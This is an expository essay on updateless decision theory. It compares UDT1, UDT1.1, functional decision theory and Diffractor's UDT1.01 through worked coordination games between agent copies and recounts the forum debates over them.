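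Suppose both copies assign a probability of 0.25 each to AA and BB, 0.26 to AB and 0.24 to BA, where the first letter is copy 1's choice. Copy 1 then values A at 10.2 and B at 9.8, while copy 2 values A at 9.8 and B at 10.2. Copy 1 therefore chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so they collect the 20 even though they share all their beliefs about the game.

However, the direction of the tilt matters. If AB stays at 0.26 and BA at 0.24, but AA rises to 0.28 and BB falls to 0.22, copy 1 values A at 9.6 and B at 10.4, while copy 2 values A at 9.2 and B at 10.8. Both therefore choose B and get nothing. For the copies to succeed, the ratio between the probabilities of AB and BA must be further from one than the ratio between the probabilities of AA and BB.

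Nesov may be right that a real M would contain some helpful asymmetry, since almost any program treats "1" and "2" a little differently somewhere. But the copies would then succeed because of an accidental detail of M's implementation, and a different detail would make them fail.

### Players who were never one agent

Dai asked McAllister whether McAllister's approach could extend to games between different players, which Dai considered the ultimate goal. If it couldn't, Dai thought the discussion might be moot. He offered a harder game that he had written for another mailing list. In it, two agents are identical except for their preferences, and neither can randomize. Both care about only one world program, so each is certain of the other's source code.

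| | Agent 2 chooses C | Agent 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Agent 1 chooses D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

The agents earn something only if they choose differently, in which case the one that chooses D gets 5 and the one that chooses C gets 4. If both try for 5 or both settle for 4, they make the same choice and get nothing. Dai saw no principled way to decide between the two good outcomes. He asked for a worked example of reasoning that would reach one of them and also give the right answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

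An agent that expects the other to make the same choice will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Dai's new game it will value both options at 0. McAllister's conditions don't settle the choice either, because one table for each good outcome would satisfy them and the builders would disagree about which to use. If each builder installed the table that favored its own agent, both agents would choose D.

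In reply, Nesov returned to the A/B game. The agent that exists before the copying controls both copies, and it can coordinate them by deciding how to respond to each number. He agreed that reasoning from this agent's position gives a simple algorithm and an actual explanation. But in most games the other player isn't your copy and never was, so no earlier agent could have decided for both of you. Nesov expected coordination problems to have a solution even for two agents with nothing in common, and two copies should be able to use that solution too. He therefore expected the A/B game to have a local solution in addition to the one in which the earlier agent decides everything in advance.

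He didn't have one to offer, and he thought that finding it would take a much better understanding of how agents discover the consequences of their decisions. Even then, he thought, the worked examples might be hard to follow. His argument depends on the expectation that strangers can coordinate in a single game without prior arrangement. Dai's harder game is a reason to doubt this, because two agents that reason alike about mirror-image payoffs will make the same choice.

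The later post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* again raises the question of how two UDT agents are supposed to predict and trust each other. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn by playing the game many times, in reality or in their imagination. Players who learn this way often arrive at a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each does best by following its part of a shared pattern as long as the others follow theirs. In Dai's harder game, the pattern could come from a coin that both agents can see. If agent 1 chose D on heads and agent 2 chose D on tails, with the other choosing C each time, they would each average 4.5.

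Learning of this kind meets only half of Dai's request. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

Better reasoning about consequences may not help the copies in the A/B game. Suppose they imagine many rounds, and in each round they choose the best reply to the letters the other copy has chosen so far. If they start with the same belief and break ties in the same way, they choose the same letter in the first round. They then have identical records, so their choices match again in the next round. This can continue forever without either copy earning anything.

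### Acting on proofs and acting on probabilities

In 2018, Demski and the LessWrong user cousin_it disagreed about which games UDT1 can solve, in the comments on cousin_it's post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. They argued over two games in which Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the matching game, each player wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither obeys. According to cousin_it, UDT1 can solve the matching game but not the obedience game.

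He was thinking of a UDT1 that acts only on proofs. Researchers have studied this approach as a way to make M precise. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one decision theory based on proof search and another based on graphical models. A counterpossible is a supposition that is logically impossible, such as a program returning something it doesn't return. In cousin_it's version, an agent that observes X looks for theorems of the form "if all my instances that observe X take this action, I will get this utility", and takes the action with the best result.

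In the matching game, Alice and Bob observe the same thing, so a single choice determines which button both press. The agent can prove that button 1 yields $100 and button 2 yields $200, so it presses button 2. In the obedience game, Alice's instruction may differ from Bob's. She would like to prove that obeying yields $500, but the payoff also depends on what an agent with Bob's instruction does. Copy 1 had the same problem in the A/B variant with unequal prizes.

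If Bob has a different instruction, Alice's obeying yields $500 or $100, and her disobeying yields $100 or nothing. She can't assign a single utility to either action without knowing what Bob does, but she can easily prove that obeying yields at least $100 and disobeying at most $100. An agent that compared those bounds would obey. So cousin_it's UDT1 fails here because it requires an exact utility, and a modest change that let it compare bounds would fix the problem in this game. The change wouldn't help in the A/B game, where each letter could earn either 0 or 20, so both have the same bounds.

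Demski had in mind a UDT1 that uses probabilities, and he didn't see why it would fail. Obeying is better, he wrote, unless the agent thinks that its own obedience is negatively correlated with the other's. Let *a* be the chance that the other player obeys if this one does, and *b* the chance that the other obeys if this one doesn't. Then

value of obeying = 500*a* + 100(1 − *a*) = 100 + 400*a*

value of disobeying = 100*b*

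Since *b* can't be more than 1, obeying is always worth more than disobeying, except when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, where both are worth $100. An agent that expects strong opposition, with *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.9, still values obeying at $140 and disobeying at $90. Demski conceded more than he had to, because a negative correlation doesn't give the agent a reason to disobey, and even a perfect one only makes it indifferent.

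Demski was less confident about the matching game. He thought UDT1 might solve it, but only with assumptions about how Alice's and Bob's choices correlate, and he suspected that firm guarantees would require UDT1.1. If Alice and Bob have exactly the same input, they can't press different buttons, so no further assumption is needed. If one of them notices a scratch on the wall, their inputs differ and the proof-based agent is stuck again. An agent with probabilities may then settle for the smaller prize, as in the coin game.

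The two of them had been using one name for different algorithms. cousin_it preferred proofs because they separate what people know about the theories from what they hope a vaguer version would do. He wrote that UDT1 with M in place of proofs might or might not solve some additional games, and that the only way to find out is to formalize M. McAllister and Nesov had reached about the same point in 2010.

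### Beliefs that come true if everyone holds them

There is another way to look for useful beliefs about copies. Instead of asking what M would deduce, one can ask which beliefs the players could all adopt without being wrong. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, builds a theory on this idea, mainly for problems in which an agent doesn't know which of several copies it is. (cousin_it complained that the theory had dropped the improvement in UDT1.1 and gone back to UDT1.)

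Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both do the same thing" or "we will do opposite things". A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes their belief correct. Agents who believe they will choose differently expect 0 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so both defect and their belief turns out to be false. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory can be seen as accepting its own linking, in which the other agent maximizes its utility as if the two decisions were independent.

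This partly answers Nesov's charge of cheating. In the A/B game, the belief that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B is self-confirming, because a copy that takes the other's part as given does best by playing its own. If both copies hold the belief, it is true even if it doesn't follow from the rules of the game.

But the reverse assignment is also self-confirming. If copy 1 adopts the first assignment and copy 2 adopts the reverse, both choose A and get nothing. Even "we will choose the same letter" is self-confirming if the copies break ties alphabetically, and they again get nothing. The copies could avoid this by ranking the possible ways of linking their choices by what each earns and using a shared rule to break ties, but that would come very close to choosing a whole policy.

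An agent that follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility given that linking. The agents don't have to be identical. In his example, a coin toss determines whether one agent or two will have the chance to buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. There is one buyer on heads and two on tails, and all profits go to a common cause. If everyone buys at a price of *x* pounds, the expected gain is

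½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

so they should buy below about 67p. Armstrong then gives each agent an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because it likes the color. Below 67p and above about 72p, the agents can safely believe that they will decide alike. Between those prices they can't. If they assumed that they would decide alike, an agent that liked the color would buy and one that didn't would refuse. If they don't assume it, neither buys, so they do in fact decide alike. The belief is true at those prices only if nobody relies on it.

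Armstrong's paper covers only decisions that are certain to be linked. It leaves out agents that will probably but not definitely decide alike, which is the usual case for programs that merely resemble each other.

Armstrong also considers Nesov's problem of players with no shared past. He imagines a mystical brand that compels its wearers to cooperate with one another. An ancestor of several agents would want all of them to take every such brand they could find, but a causal reasoner with the brand in front of her would refuse it. Agents who can commit in advance could reach the same cooperation without a brand, but if they differ, they may disagree about who should get most of the gains and then have to negotiate. Armstrong writes that his theory is incomplete without an agreed method for dividing the gains, and he assumes that one exists. In Dai's game with payoffs of 4 and 5, that method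 would have to determine which agent gets the 5.

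## Choosing the whole policy: UDT1.1

Dai proposed a repair in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. When S receives an input, it first ignores the input and works out what would follow from each complete policy it could have. It picks the best policy, then looks up what that policy prints for the input.

In McAllister's formal version, the programmer supplies a set of policies that the algorithm might, for all it knows, be implementing. Under UDT1, the mathematical intuition, M, took an input, an output and a sequence of execution histories. Now it takes a policy *f* and a sequence of histories E, and M(*f*, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E records if the algorithm implemented *f*. The expected utility of a policy is

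EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), summed over every E.

If *f*\* is the policy with the highest total, S returns *f*\*(X) on input X. The sum does not depend on the input, so S could do the whole calculation before receiving any input. If it stored *f*\*, it would never need to calculate another expected utility.

The A/B game has four policies: AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is copy 1's output and the second is copy 2's. AA and BB are worth 0, while AB and BA are worth 20. S still needs a tie-break, and alphabetical order picks AB. Each copy does this calculation separately and chooses the same policy, so copy 1 prints A, copy 2 prints B, and they receive the 20.

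Alphabetical order failed under UDT1 because each copy applied it to single letters. The odd-and-even rule would have saved UDT1, but it fails when applied to whole policies. If S took the first tied policy when its number was odd and the last when it was even, copy 1 would take AB and print A, and copy 2 would take BA and also print A. UDT1.1 can't make this mistake because it doesn't use its number until it has chosen a policy.

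Under UDT1, copy 1 chooses S(1) and predicts S(2). Under UDT1.1, each copy chooses both. McAllister's table for UDT1 left four probabilities undetermined. UDT1.1 also needs sixteen probabilities here, one for each pairing of four policies with four histories, but the definitions of the policies determine all of them, so M doesn't have to estimate any. For example, policy AB leads to the history AB with probability 1 and to the others with probability 0.

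M still has to predict everything that isn't an output of S, such as Omega's forecasts in counterfactual mugging.

In 2018, Demski suggested to cousin_it something like the view that UDT1.1 is just UDT1 with a better way to break ties. In reply, cousin_it pointed out that every decision theory needs some rule for ties. In the variant of the A/B game where AB earns 20 and BA earns 12, there is no tie among policies, so both copies pick AB without any ordering.

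The revision also fixes the proof-based agent that got stuck in the obedience game, where Alice and Bob earn the most if both press the buttons they are told to press. A proof-based UDT1.1 tries to prove what utility a whole policy yields. It can easily prove that "obey whatever the instruction is" yields $500, because the policy covers both players. "Always press button 1" yields $500, $100 or nothing, depending on the instructions, and would average $175 if the experimenter chose each instruction with a separate fair coin.

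Demski regarded UDT1.1 as a way of choosing among equilibria, since a policy with the highest common payoff is always a Nash equilibrium. If one copy could do better by switching, the switch would produce a better policy. cousin_it thought the revision made more equilibria reachable. The coin game with prizes of $10 and $20 supports Demski's description, because UDT1 could already settle into either equilibrium and UDT1.1 picks the $20 one. The A/B game supports cousin_it's, because copies running UDT1 with an even-handed M never reached an equilibrium.

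### Agents that differ

Dai called the fix straightforward only where "every agent already has the same source code and preferences." In his harder game, with payoffs of 4 and 5, the agents' preferences differ. Searching over joint plans doesn't help there because each agent most prefers the plan in which it chooses D.

In 2018, cousin_it argued that players with the same utility function don't need identical source code. Each could follow the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility. None of them would have a reason to cheat, so they wouldn't need to prove detailed theorems about one another's minds. He thought this made the idea usable in real life, unlike versions of UDT that require such proofs.

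A reader objected that if the other players have already settled on something else, a player who follows the ideal plan alone may do worse. On reflection, cousin_it preferred to say that a player is "justified in assuming" that the others will follow the plan, and he admitted that he kept changing his mind about the idea. The A/B game gives the objection some support. Two strangers who both want a high total may disagree about whether AB or BA is simpler. If the first player follows AB and the second follows BA, both print A. Exact copies avoid this because they have the same ordering, but strangers would have to acquire a shared one.

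### The number of policies

Suppose an agent acts ten times, choosing between two actions each time. Before each action after the first, it receives one of two observations. Its input is everything it has observed so far, so there is one possible input at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each input, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. Adding an eleventh step would square this number and then double it.

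The best policy can be written down in 1,023 bits, but it is hard to find. For any policy, one can invent a world where the agent gets a utility of 1 if its policy matches that one exactly, including at points it never reaches, and 0 otherwise. A search that skips some policies could miss the only one that gets 1. No shortcut is therefore safe in every possible world, so a practical agent must make assumptions about the worlds it is likely to face.

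Describing the worlds is just as hard. If a predictor may react to any feature of a policy, the chance of each observation can depend on the entire policy. A complete table would have one probability for each of the 1,023 points under each of the 2¹⁰²³ policies. An ordinary learner could learn the relevant facts as it goes, but UDT1.1 needs them in its prior beliefs before it can start comparing policies.

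UDT1 makes far fewer comparisons. In one run it chooses between two actions ten times, so it compares 20 expected utilities. But each one requires M to predict what S would do at the other 1,022 points, wherever that affects the payoff. This shifts some of the computation into M, which Dai never specified.

A single mapping from inputs to outputs can represent a strategy that unfolds over several steps, because the input at each step includes the agent's memory of the earlier ones. One participant in the early discussions doubted this at first, but later accepted it and saw an advantage in it. An agent that treats its whole past as input can work out just the output it needs now, without working out the rest of the strategy. This works if the best output doesn't depend on the mapping's other outputs, as in Dai's urn problem. It doesn't work in the A/B game, because copy 1 can't tell which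 letter to output until it has also settled copy 2's output.

### Inputs of any length

The ten-step agent has a finite list of policies to search. McAllister pointed out that a real agent can't put a limit on how much it will someday remember, and so can't put one on the length of its inputs. The number of policies is then infinite, and with two outputs and inputs of every length, even an infinite list can't contain them all.

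There may also be no best policy. Suppose the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3, ... and a predictor examines the agent's policy. The predictor pays 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the lowest-numbered input on which the agent would print A, or nothing if the agent would never print A. Every policy that prints A somewhere is worse than one that first prints A on a later input, so the maximum S looks for doesn't exist.

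Another participant replied to McAllister that any infinite object in a problem comes with a finite description, which the agent can transform into a finite description of a solution. McAllister agreed but didn't think this was enough to make Dai's procedure work. Infinite execution histories are a problem for M and U, and Dai never claimed to explain how those functions work, but he did spell out the comparison of policies as a step in the algorithm. McAllister added that both versions of UDT also sum over sequences of histories, and that the sum might not be well defined if there are infinitely many sequences.

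The participant answered that the algorithm was a definition of an optimal decision rather than instructions for computing one. An agent could approximate the optimum and improve the approximation as it gained resources. If there was no optimum, the agent's resources would limit how well it did, as in a contest to define the largest natural number. McAllister accepted this reading, though he thought a better description would specify when such approximations are possible.

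They are possible when long inputs matter little. Suppose the agent's utility is a weighted sum over worlds, with each world's utility between 0 and 1. If inputs longer than a million bits affect only worlds with a total weight of 0.001, then an agent that finds the best entries for shorter inputs and prints anything on the longer ones loses at most 0.001. In the example with the predictor, this condition fails because the entry for an input of any length can affect the entire prize.

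### What counts as input

When copy 1 compares policies, it already has the number 1. In the thread under *Functional Side Effects*, a critic argued that it can therefore choose only what the function returns on 1. McAllister answered that the agent has received the input but not yet processed it. He compared this to saving the input to a file in external memory, choosing a policy and then opening the file. Both copies go through the same steps before opening their files, so they choose the same policy. Whether one copy thereby "controls" the other seemed to him a question of wording.

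The critic worried about information that changes what the agent wants. In his example, someone will terminate copy 1 if the letters match and copy 2 if they differ. He would choose at random so that the other copy couldn't exploit him. McAllister thought that an expected change of preferences was a further reason to choose the policy early, since the future self might work against the present one. He also denied that the agent was binding itself in advance, because it runs a program that chooses a policy before reading the input.

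In the critic's example, exactly one copy survives under every policy. An agent that doesn't yet know its number, and thinks it is equally likely to be either copy, therefore has an even chance of surviving whichever policy it picks. Once the copies know their numbers, if each cares only about itself, the copy that would die under the chosen policy would rather print the other letter. Dai's condition that the copies share preferences excludes this conflict of interests.

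The critic's other, stronger point concerns the order of events in Dai's game. Omega tells the agent its number before explaining the experiment, so an agent that reads messages as they arrive would already have processed the number by the time it learned why the number mattered. The critic proposed that "input" should mean only the information an agent has not yet received or processed, and that everything else should count as part of its source code, which may change its probabilities or utilities. McAllister agreed, although he would rather say that a different agent has replaced the original one.

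On that definition, whether UDT1.1 wins depends on when the agent started setting information aside. If copy 1 has already absorbed its number, the number is part of its code, and the copy must again predict another copy whose code is slightly different. If it sets aside Omega's entire message, it also sets aside the rules of the game, so it must compare policies for every message it might ever receive, including the two in this game. Dai's formalism allows this because the agent starts with a list of possible world programs, but the search becomes far larger than the four policies of the toy problem.

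### The guard and the inmate

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, also has a version that chooses actions and one that chooses policies. Their paper uses the action version and mentions their preference for policies only in a footnote, since the difference doesn't affect the problems it covers.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a case where it does make a difference. An experimenter makes a deterministic clone of a player, then assigns one of the two to be a guard and the other an inmate. Each can cooperate or defect. An agent using the action version takes its role as given and treats the other clone's action as independent, so both defect. Agents whose policy is to cooperate in either role do better.

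To see how this works, suppose that mutual defection earns each clone 1, that a clone who defects alone earns 5, and that a clone who cooperates alone earns 0. If both cooperate, the guard earns 3 and the inmate 4. Before the roles are assigned, each clone has an even chance of either:

| Policy | Guard earns | Inmate earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
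| Cooperate only as inmate | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defect in both roles | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that knew it was about to enter this game would therefore want to follow the policy version. The post concludes that an agent using the action version wouldn't endorse using it.

The argument depends on treating the two clones' actions as independent. The post's defense is that a function can consistently recommend different actions for different roles, but this shows only that the actions could differ. The same reasoning might still produce both actions, and if each clone were confident enough of that, the version of UDT that chooses individual actions would cooperate too. An agent that chooses a whole policy doesn't need to estimate how likely the same reasoning is to produce both actions.

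After a commenter pointed out the footnote, the post's author added an update limiting the criticism to the version in the paper. The author also suggested that the policy version might work by adding a node for the policy above every individual decision in the problem's graph, then comparing the results of setting that node to each combination of decisions. The author was disappointed that the paper's main formulation left out such an important distinction.

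Policy selection doesn't require an updateless or functional theory of dependence. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based form of causal decision theory. Barnett thinks causal theorists are right about which kind of dependence matters but go wrong when predictors or simulations are involved. In ordinary causal decision theory, an agent imagines setting her act and traces the effects. If she instead imagines setting her policy, and she had that policy before the predictor studied her, the prediction can be one of the effects.

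This raises the question of what a policy is and when an agent has one, which Barnett takes up in the thesis. Under the theory, an agent also does not condition on observations made at certain times, which Barnett argues is a virtue when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances.

### Who chooses the policy, and when

The earlier an agent chooses its policy, the less it knows when it chooses. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes an updateless agent as one that keeps every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, and asks how early that time should be. The many updateless decision theorists its author talked to at a conference did not agree. On the strongest view, the agent should keep the commitments it would have made before it existed, because someone might have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point,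 the agent would know only what pure reason could tell it about the universe.

The author worries mainly that an agent with bad enough prior beliefs could follow a stupid strategy forever. UDT1.1 can learn in the ordinary sense, because a policy can tell the agent to respond to evidence. The danger comes from the sacrifices it makes for the sake of other possible worlds. In the mugging, paying costs the agent 100 in one world and brings it 10,000 in the other if Omega is reliable, so it pays as long as the world with the prize has more than a hundredth of the weight of the world where it pays. If that weight was a mistake, later evidence won't correct it.

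The post's alternative is to use evidential decision theory to choose a policy, based on everything the agent knows at the time. Such an agent should do well in any version of Newcomb's problem that it anticipates. But the author concedes that if the agent can modify itself freely, it might start as soon as it is created, when it also knows almost nothing.

In the discussion that followed in 2025, a commenter objected to describing UDT as an agent that keeps commitments, and preferred to regard only the abstract algorithm as the agent. On this view, the algorithm makes a single decision, the choice of a policy, and exists only for that decision. It influences every concrete situation in which something computes or looks up part of the result, but it makes no commitments for itself because it has no later decisions to make. The post's author had heard a similar account from Scott Garrabrant,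 another researcher in the field, but knew of no formal or even semi-formal version of UDT like this.

McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 comes fairly close, since it picks *f*\* without mentioning any input. In Dai's description, each copy receives its input, sets it aside and repeats the calculation, so each copy chooses a policy separately. The two accounts give the same result only if every copy calculates the same policy. Suppose copy 2 has more time to think and its M gives it a slight reason to prefer BA, while copy 1 has already stopped at AB. Both print A and earn nothing, even though each has chosen a whole policy.

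The commenter also thought that UDT requires too much of its single chooser, which is supposed to be an algorithm but mostly can't be one. The commenter suggested replacing it with many smaller algorithms that actually run. Each would observe the others and choose its own behavior, considering its influence on any computation that chose to listen to it. The commenter hoped this approach might also explain coordination between agents with different preferences and beliefs, but didn't yet have a formulation that seemed satisfactory.

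## When separate choices reach the best joint result

One can treat an agent with ten possible inputs as a team of ten players, each of whom chooses the output for one input. All ten want to maximize the expected utility of their joint policy, so they are playing a common-payoff game. UDT1 has each player choose alone, while UDT1.1 chooses all ten outputs together.

The players agree only because none of them updates. In a 2024 series of posts, the LessWrong user Diffractor pointed out that players who updated would each care only about the worlds where their own input occurs. The player who sees heads and the player who sees tails would then have different goals.

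With four possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are 16 policies. An Omega that predicts the output for each input can assign any payoff to each policy.

### Equilibrium and optimum

Let V(*f*) be the expected utility of policy *f*, judged by the original weights on the worlds. A policy is then a Nash equilibrium if, for every input *x* and every output *y*,

V(*f*) ≥ V(*f* with *f*(*x*) replaced by *y*).

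The best policy always passes this test, but worse ones can pass too, because the test covers only changes to a single entry. With ten inputs and two outputs, it compares a policy with only ten of the 1,023 others. Any of the remaining 1,013 could be better, as when two copies get $10 although they could have had $20.

In 2018, Jessica Taylor (jessicata on LessWrong) described a game of this kind in which each player gets 10 if both play "high", 5 if both play "low", and nothing otherwise. It has a third equilibrium, in which each plays high with probability 1/3. High and low are then worth the same, since 10 × 1/3 = 5 × 2/3, so neither player gains by changing. Each averages 3.33, less than the 5 they would get if both played low. Economists call this a Hi-Lo game, and standard game theory doesn't explain why the players should pick high.

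A team of causal decision theorists reaches an equilibrium if each predicts the others correctly, since each holds the others' outputs fixed. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether different beliefs could lead a causal reasoner to the policy that looked best in advance. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the reasoner might think she could be the predictor's simulation, in which case taking one box would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box.

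### When the payoff is a sum

Separate choices give the best policy when V is a sum with one term for each input:

V(*f*) = v₁(*f*(1)) + v₂(*f*(2)) + … + vₙ(*f*(n))

Changing one entry changes only one term, so each player can maximize its own term without knowing anything about the others. Dai's urn problem has this form, with 671 terms.

For a smaller example, suppose a copy in a red room and a copy in a blue room each print A or B. In the red room, A adds 6 to the total and B adds 4. In the blue room, A adds 3 and B adds 8. The red copy prints A, the blue copy prints B, and they earn 14. The other three policies earn 9, 7 and 12.

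UDT1 can still get this wrong if its mathematical intuition, M, thinks that the blue copy's output depends on the red copy's. Suppose M gives the blue copy a 90% chance of printing B if the red copy prints B, but only a 40% chance if the red copy prints A. The red copy then calculates

value of A = 6 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 11

value of B = 4 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 11.5

and prints B, so the copies can't earn more than 12. The blue room's terms differ by 5 and the red room's by 2, so this happens whenever the two predicted chances are more than 40 percentage points apart. For the sum to guarantee the best result, a copy's prediction about the others must not vary with its own choice, or must vary too little to outweigh its own term. Logical correlation, which helps copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can only do harm here.

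Now add a bonus of *k* if the two letters match. The red copy's letter comes first:

| Bonus | AA | AB | BA | BB | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 12 | AB |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 13 | AB |
| 4 | 13 | 14 | 7 | 16 | BB |
| 10 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 22 | BB |

Let *r* be the probability the red copy assigns to the blue copy printing A, regardless of what the red copy prints. If we leave out the blue room's own term, printing A is worth 6 + *kr* and printing B is worth 4 + *k*(1 − *r*), so the red copy prints A if *r* is above ½ − 1/*k*.

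If the bonus is below 2, it can't outweigh either copy's own preference. The red copy prints A and the blue copy prints B whatever they believe about each other, and AB is still the best policy.

With a bonus between 2 and 5, the best policy is BB. The blue copy still prints B regardless of its beliefs, but the red copy has to foresee this. At *k* = 4, the red copy prints B only if *r* is below ¼. If it thinks the blue copy is equally likely to print either letter, it values A at 8 and B at 6, so it prints A and the copies earn 14 instead of 16. A better M would solve this problem.

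When *k* is above 5, AA becomes a second equilibrium, and accurate predictions no longer guarantee the best joint result. Suppose *k* is 10 and each copy is 80% sure that the other will print A. The red copy values A at 14 and B at 6. The blue copy values A at 3 + 8 = 11 and B at 8 + 2 = 10. Both print A, as each expected, and they earn 19 instead of the 22 they would earn if both printed B.

For two copies with two possible outputs each, the interaction is the sum of the payoffs of AA and BB minus the sum of the payoffs of AB and BA. It is zero exactly when the payoff splits into a separate term for each copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with summed payoffs it is 6 + 2 − 5 − 5 = −2, so that game isn't additive. Separate choices still work there because the interaction only reduces the gain from cooperating from 3 when the other copy defects to 1 when it cooperates. In Dai's A/B game the interaction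 is −40, and neither copy's choice has a separate effect on the payoff that could outweigh it.

### Diffractor's UDT1.01

Diffractor wrote the 2024 series after trying to help Demski and another researcher turn updateless decision theory into an algorithm with provable properties. Diffractor calls the version in the series UDT1.01 because it returns to something close to UDT1.

Searching every policy takes far too long, but Diffractor saw a deeper problem, which is that UDT1.1 has to cope with every way a world might react to every policy. Learning theory suggests that no algorithm can learn to do well in such a wide range of worlds. For example, to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no property of 20-bit strings, a learner has to see nearly all 1,048,576 answers. Given that the property belongs to a suitably small family, it needs far fewer examples.

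So Diffractor restricted the worlds and chose a weaker goal. The agent would ignore coordination between branches and look for a policy that no small change improves, in the hope that this policy would be pretty good.

The restriction concerns how the agent's policy affects what it observes. At any point in its history, the chance of the next observation may depend on what the agent would do elsewhere, because something may be predicting it. The environment is *locally affine* if this chance is always a constant plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of the agent's actions. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each numbered 0 and 1, and let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that the agent takes action 1 at two later points. An affine rule might be

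chance of observation 1 = 0.3 + 0.2*x* − 0.1*y*.

Switching to action 1 at the first point raises the chance by 20 percentage points, whatever the agent does at the second. If the rule were 0.3 + 0.4*xy*, the effect of *x* would depend on *y*.

The weights measure how much each decision influences the observation. Diffractor calls their absolute values an *influence measure*. Here these values are 0.2 and 0.1.

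An affine environment takes far fewer numbers to describe. For the ten-step agent with 1,023 possible inputs, the rule at each point has 1,023 weights and a constant, so the whole environment takes 1,047,552 numbers.

In other environments, an agent with a guess about its own default policy can replace a curved rule with an affine approximation, the tangent at that policy. For 0.3 + 0.4*xy* with both defaults at one half, the tangent is 0.2 + 0.2*x* + 0.2*y*. It is exact at the default policy but gives 0.6 instead of 0.7 when *x* and *y* are both 1.

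### How long an early commitment lasts

Diffractor used influence measures to study the fear that an updateless agent will follow a foolish early plan forever. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an agent reaches some situation with probability μ under its default policy. Roughly, μ limits how much its action there can matter through ordinary consequences. The action's influence *m* on the agent's first observation limits how much it can matter through a prediction made at the start.

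An agent that has just seen ten fair coin tosses is in a situation with a probability of about 0.001. If *m* is 0.03, the effect on the start could be about 30 times as important as the ordinary consequences, so the agent will mostly do what would have made the start go well. If *m* is 0.00001, it will mostly deal with its current situation. This is a rule of thumb, because the action may also influence other points, each of which counts in proportion to its probability.

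Diffractor calls an environment *strongly* locally affine if its rules give probabilities between 0 and 1 for every policy. In that case the influences on any one observation can't add up to more than 1. Taking action 1 wherever its weight is positive and action 0 everywhere else makes the observation as likely as possible, and doing the opposite makes it as unlikely as possible. The sum of the influences is the difference between these two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. In the example, the probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, so the influences add up to 0.3.

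The agent should therefore expect to reach at most one situation where *m* is greater than μ. The expected number of such situations is the sum of their values of μ, which is less than the sum of their values of *m*, and that sum is at most 1. The limit of 1 also rules out a world that rewards one exact policy and harshly punishes any departure from it, because every decision in such a world has a large influence on the start.

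The guarantee holds only on average, so an agent on a very improbable path might defer to its early plan forever. It also doesn't cover the tangent approximations, since a tangent can give numbers below 0 or above 1. Diffractor wanted a stronger result, that the share of decisions governed by any early situation shrinks to zero over time, and stated a condition that would establish it. The post offers the condition as a goal and doesn't prove that any agent meets it.

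### Affine probabilities, curved utility

Even a locally affine environment doesn't make separate choices optimal, because expected utility can still be curved. Diffractor's example is the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability, *p*, that the agent fights. Both probabilities are affine in *p*, but the expected utility is

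0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*².

It is highest at *p* = ¼, where it equals 9/16.

This version has only one input, so it involves no second copy. To add one, suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent sees a red or a blue card, and that the monster's probability of preparing is the average of the agent's probabilities of fighting on red and on blue. Expected utility is highest when that average is ¼, so the two probabilities must add up to ½. The best probability of fighting on red is therefore ½ minus the probability on blue, and a copy that sees red can't calculate it without knowing what the policy does on blue.

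Diffractor proposes improving the policy in small steps. The agent starts with a guess about what it does on every input, calculates whether taking an action slightly more often would help, adjusts the guess and repeats. This method is called gradient ascent. Neural networks are trained by running it in the opposite direction to reduce errors.

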